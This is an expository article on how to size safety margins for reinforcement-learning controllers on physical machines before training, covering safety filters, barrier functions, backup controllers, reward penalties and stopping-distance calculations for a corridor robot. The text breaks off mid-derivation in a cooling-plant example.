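# Safety margins in safe reinforcement learning: how to set their size before training

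## What a safety margin is for, and the example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is a way of building a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, reads the state of a system (positions, speeds, temperatures), chooses an action such as a motor command, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it adjusts its *policy*, the learned rule that picks an action from the current state, to increase the total reward. Some actions can cause damage on a physical machine, so engineers set a *hard limit*, a measured value that the machine must never cross, such as the position of a wall or a maximum temperature. They also add a safeguard that corrects the policy near that limit. The *safety margin* is the gap between the hard limit and the point at which the safeguard begins to act. Its width is difficult to choose before training because nobody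 has yet seen the policy act.

### Why a learning agent tries bad actions

An untrained policy performs badly because it has not learned anything yet, but the danger continues past the first few minutes of training because the agent also takes bad actions on purpose. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, train an agent to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it there. At each step, the agent has a small probability of ignoring its current policy and acting at random. These random actions produce poor runs, and performance can get worse for a while in the middle of training, but without them the agent would never find the better actions.

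Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Open Ant* with a real four-legged robot, which learned to walk from its own experience in about an hour. One of their two algorithms starts with purely random commands. They cut this phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. The other algorithm acted at random on roughly one decision in four. A leg broke during one trial. The robot's designers had expected such damage, so they chose large motors, joint limits that keep the legs from colliding, and printed parts that a researcher can replace in minutes. Mistakes are more serious on most other machines, and more serious still when the machine is next to a wall or a person.

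The agent can also be trained to respect the limit, commonly by subtracting something from the reward for each violation or by capping the expected total of violations. But the agent then learns where the limit is by violating it. Even after training, policies learned under such soft constraints may do well in practice but carry no formal guarantee, as Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a learned safeguard helps only partly. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug, with a second learned component that hands control to a recovery policy when an action looks risky or unfamiliar. Across their tasks, this cut unsafe events by 13.4 to 57.1 percent compared with earlier recovery-based methods. Some unsafe events remained, and Shithil and Liu do not claim that their method prevents all violations.

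### Why a safeguard at the limit acts too late

The simplest safeguard, which leaves the policy alone until the system reaches the hard limit and then stops the system, can act too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still within the limit, but it will reach the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second, and no brake can prevent that.

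The example separates two sets of states. The constraint set $C_A$ holds every state that respects the limit now. The *safe set* $C_S$ holds the states from which the system can still respect the limit for all future time. It lies inside $C_A$ and has the property that

$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0,$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$. The car is in $C_A$ and not in $C_S$. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safe set has no existence apart from a controller: its size and shape depend on what the controller does and on how hard the actuators can push. Safety is thus a property of the *closed loop*, meaning the system together with the policy and its safeguards, running as one. (Usage varies here. Yun and colleagues write "safe set" for what Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set, which can mislead a reader who moves between the two.)

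The safeguard usually has two components. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would lead towards the limit. A *backup controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over, or defines the correction, when the policy gets too close to the limit. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires the backup controller to keep the system in a small region known to be safe once it is there. The controller must also bring the system back from the states around that region within a fixed time, without crossing the limit.

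Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which such a safeguard saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so a pull-up that started near the ground would not have prevented a crash.

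In theory, moving the trigger from the hard limit to the edge of the safe set works if the safeguard can react instantly, but real controllers update their commands in steps. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) measured the effect of these steps on a simulated car moving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with a new command every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. When the filter acted exactly at the edge of the safe set, only 5 to 11 of 100 runs stayed free of collisions, depending on the step length. Acting one step earlier raised that to 67 to 86 runs.

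These numbers come from a harsh test, since the controller under the filter was deliberately set up to ignore the obstacles. It was a conventional planner, not a learned policy. The test was also easy in one respect, because the filter had the car's exact position and an exact model of its motion. At 0.3 m/s the car covers only 3 cm in the shortest step, and that was enough to make most runs fail. According to Borquez, the collisions that remained with the earlier trigger have a related cause, which is that the calculation of the safe set itself assumed the controller could adjust its command continuously.

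### What the margin has to cover

Four things can carry the system past the point where the safeguard begins to act.

- **Inertia.** A moving system keeps moving after the correction starts, because the actuators can change its speed only so fast.
- **Response time.** Sensing, computing and moving an actuator take time, and until they finish the old command still applies.
- **Overshoot.** A backup controller that steers the system to a chosen point may carry it past that point before it settles.
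- **Model error.** The safeguard predicts the system's motion with a model, and the model is partly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that when the real system deviates significantly from its model, safety guarantees derived from the model no longer hold.

Industrial safety engineering has a precedent for adding up such a list. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a minimum separation between the two, which Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, write as

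$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* (2023) defines $S_h$ as the distance the person moves, while $S_r$ covers the robot's reaction time and $S_s$ its stopping distance. $C$ allows for a person's reach, and the two $Z$ terms cover uncertainty about where the person and the robot are. Together, these terms account for response time, inertia and one kind of model error. There is no separate term for overshoot, presumably because a robot that brakes to a halt has no target to overshoot. But a backup controller that steers the system back to a set position can overshoot that position.

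### Why the size has to be fixed before training

Training on hardware leaves little room to start with a rough margin, watch for near misses and adjust, as one could in most engineering. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states that in safe exploration every intermediate policy has to be safe, including the first, not just the final one. It also assumes that nobody can halt the run just before an unsafe state, which is realistic for anything with momentum.

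Learning the margin from experience is also difficult because the policy changes with every update, so a record of how it approached the wall in the past does little to predict how it will approach the wall later. Practitioners often pick a number by hand instead, as in the 2018 safety-layer experiments. Borquez calls this practice ad hoc. It can work, but it takes manual tuning and may make the filter more cautious than it needs to be. Tuning also requires trial runs, and on hardware a run with too small a margin can cause the accident that the margin is meant to prevent.

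The margin can be calculated before training because none of its four terms requires knowledge of the policy. Braking strength, delay, the backup controller's behaviour and the model's accuracy are properties of the machine and its safeguards, so an engineer can measure or bound them beforehand. The calculation can then assume the worst about the policy. Borquez's earlier trigger does this by assuming that, during the one step before the filter acts, the command and any disturbance both drive the car towards the obstacle as fast as they can. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that such safeguards work regardless of what is inside the main controller, so engineers don't have to verify them again when that controller changes. This independence is necessary when a policy changes thousands of times in an afternoon. However, assuming the worst makes the margin more cautious than it usually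 needs to be, because a real policy seldom behaves that badly.

A margin set before training can change later. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes that the agent starts inside a known safe set, which can grow but never shrink as data about the system accumulate. Under that scheme, experience can justify a smaller margin, but the first margin has to be adequate before the agent has any experience. Shithil and Liu similarly trained their robot arm's recovery policy on human demonstrations and set the intervention thresholds from existing data before online learning began, because practising recovery close to failure could itself cause damage.

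### Other quantities with the same name

Control engineers use "margin" in a different sense, for how much a system can change before it becomes unstable. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) applies two such margins to learned controllers. The *gain margin* is the factor by which one can scale the controller's commands up or down before the system becomes unstable. The *delay margin* is the longest delay one can add to the measurements before the system becomes unstable. Both describe stability rather than distance, and a stable controller can still hit a wall on its way to the point where it settles. The delay margin is also different from response time, which is a delay the system actually has.

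Other papers use the term "safety margin" differently. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the gain margins of controllers that enforce a limit, meaning how far one can scale the command before the system stops being safe. Kim and colleagues use it for the value, along a predicted path, of a *barrier function*, a function of the state that is zero at the limit and positive inside it. That value changes as the system moves, while the margin discussed here is a number that a designer chooses once.

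The meaning furthest from a physical gap comes from reinforcement learning itself. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the safety margin as the number of consecutive random actions an agent can take before its expected loss of reward exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the video game Pong, the number is large while the ball is far away and small when it is about to reach the paddle. A human supervisor can use this measure to decide when to pay attention. In another game, Beamrider, the lowest 5 percent of these margins contained 47 percent of the agent's losses. But the margin is measured in steps and based on reward, which may have nothing to do with a wall. Grushin and colleagues also calibrate it by replaying a trained agent's episodes many times with random actions mixed in, so it can't be used at the start of training.

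### The corridor robot

All calculations from here on use the same example. A robot learns a task while moving in a corridor 2 m wide, and the walls are the hard limit. Its policy may command any motion the motors can produce, including driving straight at a wall at full speed.

| Parameter | Value | Term it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor width | 2 m | the room available |
| Top speed | 1 m/s | inertia, response time |
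| Acceleration and braking | up to 2 m/s² | inertia |
| Response time | 0.15 s | response time |
| Damping ratio of the backup controller | 0.6 | overshoot |
| Possible shortfall of real braking against the model | 20% | model error |
| Possible error in the position reading | 0.02 m | model error |

The damping ratio describes how a controller settles on its target. A standard second-order system that starts from rest approaches the target without passing it if the ratio is 1 or above. Below 1, it overshoots and comes back, and the overshoot grows as the ratio falls. The reading error counts as model error because every prediction the safeguard makes starts from the measured position.

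The corridor has a wall on each side, so its usable width is its full width minus twice the margin. The robot is a point, so its size doesn't affect the calculations. For a real robot, the designer would have to add the distance from its centre to its outer edge, much as Borquez enlarged the obstacles by 0.17 m to account for the body of the simulated car.

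## Choosing where the margin acts

A designer who has chosen a 10 cm margin for the corridor robot still has to decide which part of the software will apply it. There are five common options.

| Place | What the designer changes | When the margin acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit inside a safety filter | The filter treats a line 10 cm in front of the wall as the wall | On every step |
| Barrier condition | An extra amount goes into the inequality that the filter checks | On every step |
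| Backup controller | The backup controller takes over 10 cm from the wall | On every step |
| Reward | The agent loses reward whenever it is within 10 cm of the wall | On average, through learning |
| Cost budget | The agent trains with a lower cap on its expected total of violations | On average, through learning |

A filter or a backup controller can change a command before it reaches the motors. A margin in the reward or the budget changes only what the agent learns, so the policy's commands reach the motors unchanged.

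### Penalty zones and cost budgets

A penalty zone takes the least work, because it needs no model and no second controller. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses one for a robot arm. At every step the reward includes the term

$$r = -\beta \sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}[\,d(x_i) < d_{\min}\,]}{d(x_i) + \epsilon},$$

where $d(x_i)$ is the distance from a point on the arm's tool to the nearest obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the safety margin, $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The term is zero while every point is outside the margin, and it grows steeply close to contact. The paper acknowledges that this gives no formal guarantee: if a shortcut through the zone earns more than the penalty costs, the best policy takes the shortcut.

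The gap that a trained policy keeps therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as the width of the zone. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the results are sensitive to this weight. A larger penalty doesn't always help. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated agent had to get past a pillar with a radius of 3 cm and lost 0.2 of reward for each step in contact with it. Raising this penalty to 1 produced no margin in a preliminary run with two random seeds: once the pillar's radius was 4.5 cm or more, no attempt succeeded without a collision. A penalty for contact alone is zero whether the agent passes at 2 mm or 2 cm, so it doesn't encourage the wider gap. The paper adds a reward term that also penalises nearness, although such terms can send a robot on detours.

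A cost budget limits a total instead. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, for example 1 if the robot touches a wall and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ should earn as much reward as possible subject to

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget for one episode. The designer adds a margin by training with a smaller $d$ than the task really allows. Many algorithms do this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises for as long as the average cost exceeds the budget. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews several algorithms of this family and notes that all of them "constrain an expectation".

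*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows with an example that a policy can meet its budget on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. The policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget of 25, but each of those ten episodes has a cost of four times the budget. The policy would still comply if the designer lowered the budget to 10. For the corridor robot, a further problem is that no value of $d$ corresponds to a number of centimetres from the wall.

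Lowering the budget sometimes works. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on camera images, a learner with a Lagrange multiplier kept to tighter limits and earned less reward as a result. Tetteh and Fleming also found, on simulated running robots with a speed limit, that training with a lower budget could bring even the worst tenth of episodes within the original budget, though they ran these comparisons with a single seed. But when they tried four families of stricter constraints on navigation among dense hazards, the reward fell towards zero and the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130, against a budget of 25. They link the difference to how often a policy completes an episode both safely and successfully, which a designer can observe only after training.

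Setting the budget to zero doesn't turn it into a limit on every step. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (2026) tried this with a building's temperature. Some episodes began with the temperature already outside the comfort range, so every policy had some expected violation, and the multiplier rose to its maximum in all ten runs. The two learners still had 7.49 and 12.65 kelvin-hours of violation.

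*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a penalty with an override. When a check predicted a violation, one version replaced the action, which ruled out hard violations by construction. The other version only added a penalty through a Lagrange multiplier, and its rate of hard violations was 7.95 percent on a pendulum and 35.40 percent on a quadrotor. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a budget into an override by dividing the remaining budget into a cost threshold for each step and changing any action that exceeds the threshold.

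### The safety layer of 2018

An influential early filter of this kind comes from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They wanted no violations at all during training and put the margin in the limit that the filter enforces. Their filter, which they call a safety layer, needs to know how an action will change each protected quantity $\bar c_i$, such as a position or a temperature, over one step. A small neural network $g$ supplies this through a model that is linear in the action:

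$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^\top a,$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one, $a$ the action, and $w_i$ the network's weights. They trained the network once for each task, before any reinforcement learning, on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's choice $\mu(s)$ that keeps each prediction at or below a limit $C_i$. This is normally an optimisation problem that a computer has to solve at every step. If no more than one limit matters at a time, however, the answer has a closed form:

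$$\lambda_i^* = \frac{\max(0,\, e_i)}{\lVert g_i \rVert^2}, \qquad a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda_{i^*}^*\, g_{i^*}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the network's output for limit $i$, and $e_i$ is the amount by which the model predicts the policy's action would exceed that limit. For a safe action, $e_i$ is zero or negative, so $\lambda_i^*$ is zero and the action is unchanged. The index $i^*$ marks the limit with the largest $\lambda_i^*$. For example, suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 in one step. The policy proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. Then $\lambda^* = 0.05/0.01 = 5$, and the corrected velocity is $1 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which moves the ball exactly to 0.9.

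Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one or three dimensions, to follow a target that moved every two seconds. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in each dimension, but the layer enforced limits of 0.1 and 0.9. In the other two, the agent steered a spaceship with thrusters, either along a corridor of width 1 or inside a diamond-shaped arena, and the layer kept a gap of 0.05 from each wall. Dalal and colleagues chose these gaps by hand, "to allow slack for avoidance actions in the presence of inertia".

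With the layer, no violations occurred in any of the ten seeds for any task, and the agents learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, the algorithm found a working policy only with the layer, because so many episodes ended at a wall without it.

For comparison, they removed the layer and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the agent came within a distance $M$ of the boundary. They tried six values of $M$ (0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.2 and 0.23), again with ten seeds each. At every value, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The results showed no trend with $M$, and the best value differed from task to task. In the spaceship tasks, even with the best $M$, the penalty lowered the reward on balance.

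The narrowest of these zones was wider than the 0.05 gap that was enough for the spaceship's filter, and the widest was more than four times as wide, so insufficient width can't explain the failures. The filter succeeded with less room because it changed the actions themselves. The comparison tested only one penalty size per domain and one learning algorithm. Another penalty might have reduced the violations, but no penalty can stop an action that the policy has already chosen.

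The experiments provide much less evidence about how large a margin should be. Zero violations at a gap of 0.05 show that 0.05 was enough, but not whether 0.02 would have been. Inertia alone would suggest a larger gap for the spaceship, which thrust can only slow gradually, than for the ball, whose velocity the agent set directly, but the ball had the larger gap. The two domains differ in other ways, including how long each action lasts, so both gaps may have been reasonable. But there is no rule behind them that a designer could apply to another machine. Scaling them to the 2 m corridor would give 0.2 m and 0.1 m, but the robot's braking distance doesn't depend on the corridor's width.

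The random episodes that trained the model ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary, which is harmless in simulation. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would have a conservative backup controller take over at a stricter limit than the operator's, and someone would have to choose that limit too.

### The barrier condition

The safety layer leaves an action alone until the next step would cross the tightened limit. For a heavy or fast machine that can be too late, and a barrier function lets the filter begin sooner. For the corridor robot, let $h$ be the distance to the nearer wall in metres. The *barrier condition* is

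$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1,$$

so $h$ may lose at most a fraction $\eta$ of its value in one step. With $\eta = 0.2$, the robot may come 20 cm closer in a step when it is 1 m from the wall, but only 2 cm closer when it is 10 cm away. If $h$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. As *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains, this parameter determines how soon the filter begins to override the policy. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, call the choice delicate, because it trades performance against caution. At $\eta = 1$ the condition only requires the next $h$ to be non-negative, which is the rule that the safety layer of 2018 applies to its tightened limit.

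The filter can only check a prediction of the next state, $\hat x_{t+1}$, and the prediction may be wrong. Designers therefore add a margin $\rho$:

$$h(\hat x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \rho.$$

Kushwaha and Biron prove that if the real $h$ after one step is lower than predicted by no more than $\rho$, the extra amount covers the error and the original condition still holds. If the shortfall stays within $\rho$ at every step, the robot never crosses the limit. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses the same inequality and calls the shortfall the barrier loss. The margin only has to cover the loss of a single step, because the filter starts from a new measurement at each step.

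### From a condition margin to a distance margin

$\rho$ is a *condition margin*, an extra amount in the inequality that the filter enforces at each step. A *distance margin* is a gap in the measured quantity itself. Both are in metres when $h$ is in metres, so they are easy to confuse, but their values usually differ.

Suppose that the model is exact and the robot stands still, so that the next $h$ equals the present one. The filter allows this only if

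$$h \ge (1-\eta)h + \rho \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \eta h \ge \rho \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; h \ge \frac{\rho}{\eta}.$$

The robot cannot rest closer to the wall than $\rho/\eta$. With a condition margin of $\rho = 0.01$ m and $\eta = 0.2$, the distance margin is 0.05 m.

The same number describes the approach. Subtracting $\rho/\eta$ from both sides of the filter's inequality gives

$$h(\hat x_{t+1}) - \frac{\rho}{\eta} \ge (1-\eta)\left(h(x_t) - \frac{\rho}{\eta}\right),$$

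which is the plain barrier condition for a wall that stands $\rho/\eta$ further into the corridor. A robot that starts 1 m from the real wall can be at 0.81 m after one step, 0.66 m after two and 0.54 m after three. It gets ever closer to 0.05 m without reaching it.

The conversion depends heavily on $\eta$, as these values for a condition margin of 0.01 m show:

| $\eta$ | Distance margin | Usable width of the 2 m corridor |
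|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 m | 1.98 m |
| 0.5 | 0.02 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.2 | 0.05 m | 1.90 m |
| 0.1 | 0.10 m | 1.80 m |
| 0.05 | 0.20 m | 1.60 m |

An engineer who lowers $\eta$ to make the robot slow down earlier also widens the margin, perhaps unintentionally. If a paper reports $\rho$ but not $\eta$, readers cannot calculate the gap.

An error of 1 cm per step can require a gap of 5 cm because errors accumulate. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) derives how far $h$ can fall under a filter with no margin when the real $h$ can be up to $\delta$ below its expected value at each step. In the notation used here, $h$ can sink as low as $-\delta/\eta$, which is 5 cm beyond the wall for an error of 1 cm and $\eta = 0.2$. At that depth, the filter requires $h$ to recover by 1 cm per step, but the error cancels that recovery. Moving the wall inwards by $\rho/\eta$, with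 $\rho = \delta$, exactly offsets this drift.

The full drift happens only if the error points towards the wall at every step. Brakes that are always weaker than modelled would produce such an error, while random noise would mostly cancel out. Cosner and colleagues use this difference to calculate failure probabilities that are much less pessimistic than the worst case. Their guarantee covers only the moments when the controller takes a sample, so motion between samples needs its own allowance.

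The conversion gives the gap for a robot at rest, and a moving robot needs a larger one. A force command has little or no effect on position within one step, so a filter that uses only position has nothing to correct. For such cases, Kushwaha and Biron use a barrier that combines position and velocity, $\alpha(p - p_{\min}) + \beta\dot p$, where $p$ is the position, $p_{\min}$ its limit, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. If $\alpha = 1$, the barrier equals the distance to the wall when the robot stands still, and the formula $\rho/\eta$ still applies. When the robot moves towards the wall, the barrier is smaller than the distance, so the filter begins to act further from the wall.

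The actuators also have to be strong enough to deliver what the inequality requires. If they aren't, no allowed action satisfies it, and filters commonly include a slack variable that permits a violation but penalizes it. Kushwaha and Biron's one-step guarantee doesn't hold on steps that use slack. A larger $\rho$ makes such steps more likely, so a margin that is too large can weaken the protection it was meant to add. Before training, they divide the actuation authority, the most that the actuators can change the barrier in one step, by $\rho$ and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. This is only a rule of thumb. One of their tasks worked at 1.38, and another failed at 0.91.

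Some filters check every step but don't strictly enforce the inequality. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for walking robots, simulates possible movements and penalises those in which a foot comes within a margin $m$ of an obstacle. It can still choose a movement that enters the margin if the alternatives are worse. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the barrier condition to hold on average over the next states that a learned model predicts are possible. This bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps but doesn't guarantee safety.

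### The threshold for a backup controller

With a backup controller, the margin is the distance between the hard limit and the threshold at which the controller takes over. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system on a real rover and tested it in corridors about 2 m wide, using a policy they had trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The system monitored three zones around the rover. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s if an obstacle was in the outer zone and at 1 m/s if one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person gave permission to continue.

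They set the zones by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor and the braking was hard to predict. To check the front zones, they drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. They kept the side zones smaller, since larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. They considered this acceptable because the policy could not command more than 1 m/s, so the smaller side zones were safe only with that speed cap. When they doubled the policy's output to simulate an attack, the rover weaved closer to the walls and the zones had to limit its speed, but it never needed an emergency stop.

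A switch also needs a second threshold for handing control back, because with only one the system could flip back and forth between controllers at the boundary. On a pendulum, Nesti and colleagues computed an index that reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller can recover. The backup took over at 1 and returned control only when the index had dropped to 0.1. They note that a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside this region to a state beyond recovery, so a monitor should check the predicted next state rather than the current one. They left this check out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

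Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare the two designs in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and can make the commands chatter. A switch avoids the optimisation but limits the policy to the region from which the backup controller is proven to recover. Some methods adjust the switching threshold during operation, but Trakas and colleagues note that these methods' guarantees hold only on average over time.

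A designer can also apply the margin in more than one place. *CBF-RL* (2025) runs a filter during training and adds a reward based on the barrier function, so that the finished policy can act safely without the filter. Once the filter is removed, however, no other part of the system can correct an individual action.

The corridor robot's policy may drive at a wall from the first step, so its margin has to go in a filter or in the threshold of a backup controller. The total is easiest to express in metres, because stopping distance, travel during a delay and overshoot are all distances. If the allowance for model error is expressed as a condition margin, the designer has to divide it by $\eta$ before adding it to the rest. If the filter's inequality already contains $\rho$, it produces a gap of $\rho/\eta$, and tightening the limit for the same error would count it twice.

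## Inertia: how far the system travels after the correction begins

Suppose the corridor robot is driving straight at a wall at 1 m/s when the safeguard triggers full braking. How far it still travels depends on whether its commands set a velocity or a force. If they set a velocity, as for the ball in the 2018 safety-layer experiments, the robot can stop approaching the wall within the same step, so inertia adds nothing to the margin. If they set a force, as for the spaceship, braking changes the acceleration, and the speed falls only gradually.

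With a constant deceleration $b$, a speed $v$ falls to zero in $v/b$ seconds. The average speed during that time is $v/2$, so the stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{b} = \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the corridor robot is moving at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in half a second, after travelling 0.25 m. Doubling the speed would quadruple this distance, while doubling the deceleration would halve it. Only the component of velocity towards the wall matters, so a robot driving parallel to the wall has no stopping distance towards it.

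Many robots accept velocity commands, but their motors still have to produce the change in speed. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) compare assuming direct control of velocity to assuming unlimited force, since changing velocity instantly would require unlimited force. They accept that the simplification might work at low speeds. At 0.1 m/s the corridor robot stops in 2.5 mm, so ignoring inertia hardly matters, but at 1 m/s it travels 25 cm before stopping, which the simplification leaves out.

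### Why a barrier on position alone fails

Suppose a filter checks the barrier condition every 0.05 s, with $h$ as the distance to the wall and $\eta = 0.2$, so that $h$ may lose at most 20 percent per step. At 1 m/s the robot covers 5 cm per step, so the filter lets it continue at full speed as long as the gap is at least 25 cm. If the gap is exactly 25 cm, it shrinks to 20 cm one step later, and the condition then allows a loss of only 4 cm. Full braking shortens the next step by just 2.5 mm, to 4.75 cm, so no command satisfies the condition. The robot needs 25 cm to stop, so even if it brakes fully from here, it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

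A smaller $\eta$ triggers the filter earlier. With $\eta = 0.1$, it triggers once the gap is below 50 cm, which leaves enough room to stop. But at the next step, with 45 cm left, no command satisfies the condition again, so the outcome depends on how the software handles an inequality with no solution. Chen and colleagues note that such designs rely on tuning, and that good test results guarantee nothing about untested cases.

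The underlying problem is the barrier's *relative degree*, which Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define as the number of times one has to differentiate the barrier before the command appears. In their example, a car must stay at least a distance $\delta$ behind another car moving at a constant speed $v_0$. The barrier is the gap minus $\delta$, and its rate of change is $v_0 - v$, where $v$ is the speed of the car behind. The command is an acceleration, which doesn't appear in that expression, so whether the barrier condition holds depends entirely on the system's natural motion, according to *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026). The acceleration appears only after a second differentiation, so the relative degree is 2.

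### Combining position and speed

A *higher-order barrier function* repairs this by adding the speed to the barrier, as Kushwaha and Biron's combined barrier does. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed towards it, so that $\dot d = -v$. Xiao and Belta's construction starts with $\psi_0 = d$ and defines

$$\psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \alpha_1(\psi_0) = \alpha_1(d) - v,$$

where $\alpha_1$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The filter then enforces

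$$\dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2(\psi_1) \ge 0,$$

with a second function $\alpha_2$ of the same type. This inequality contains the acceleration, because $\dot\psi_1$ contains $\dot v$. It keeps $\psi_1$ from becoming negative, so the speed never exceeds $\alpha_1(d)$. Since that speed limit falls to zero at the wall, $d$ cannot become negative either.

The choice of $\alpha_1$ determines the size of the gap. The simplest is $\alpha_1(d) = kd$, which allows a speed proportional to the distance. A robot that follows this speed limit down to the wall has to decelerate at $kv$. The corridor robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so at its top speed of 1 m/s, $k$ can be at most 2 per second and the gap has to be at least 0.5 m, twice the stopping distance. With $k = 4$ the gap would be only 0.25 m, but the filter would require braking at 4 m/s², which the robot can't do. Xiao and Belta recognise this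 conflict with actuator limits and propose weighting the functions to manage it. In their cruise-control simulations, the results depended heavily on whether the functions were linear, quadratic or square roots.

A square root gives the exact distance. With $\alpha_1(d) = \sqrt{2bd}$, the speed limit $v \le \sqrt{2bd}$ is the same as $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. Chen and colleagues write the result directly as a barrier. In the notation used here, for a robot moving towards the wall, it is

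$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration towards the wall. Under full braking, $a = -b$ and $\dot h = 0$. There is thus always a command within the actuators' limits that keeps $h$ from falling, which the barrier on position alone could not offer. The barrier also has relative degree 1 while the robot is moving, so an ordinary filter can use it.

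Higher-order barriers protect only the states in which every function in the chain is non-negative. If the robot is already at the wall and moving into it, $\psi_1$ is negative for any choice of $\alpha_1$, as Xiao and Belta point out. The method can also leave some actuators unused. Yun and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling. Thrust affects the altitude sooner than rotation does, so the higher-order condition adjusted thrust alone. It kept every episode safe, but the position error was 3.71 m, compared with 0.59 m for Yun and colleagues' own method, which can also use rotation.

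### A cooling plant

Temperature can keep rising after cooling starts for the same reason that a robot keeps moving after it brakes. Suppose a process heats up at a constant rate $r$ without cooling, and the plant can lower the temperature at a rate of up to $u_{\max}$. Cooling is off when the safeguard orders full power, and it then builds up with a time constant $\tau$:

$$u(t) = u_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

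After one time constant the cooling has reached 63 percent of its maximum. The temperature $T$ changes at the rate

$$\dot T = r - u_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right),$$

and it peaks when this rate is zero, at

$$t^* = -\tau \ln\left(1 - \frac{r}{u_{\max}}\right).$$

Integrating $\dot T$ from zero to $t^*$ gives

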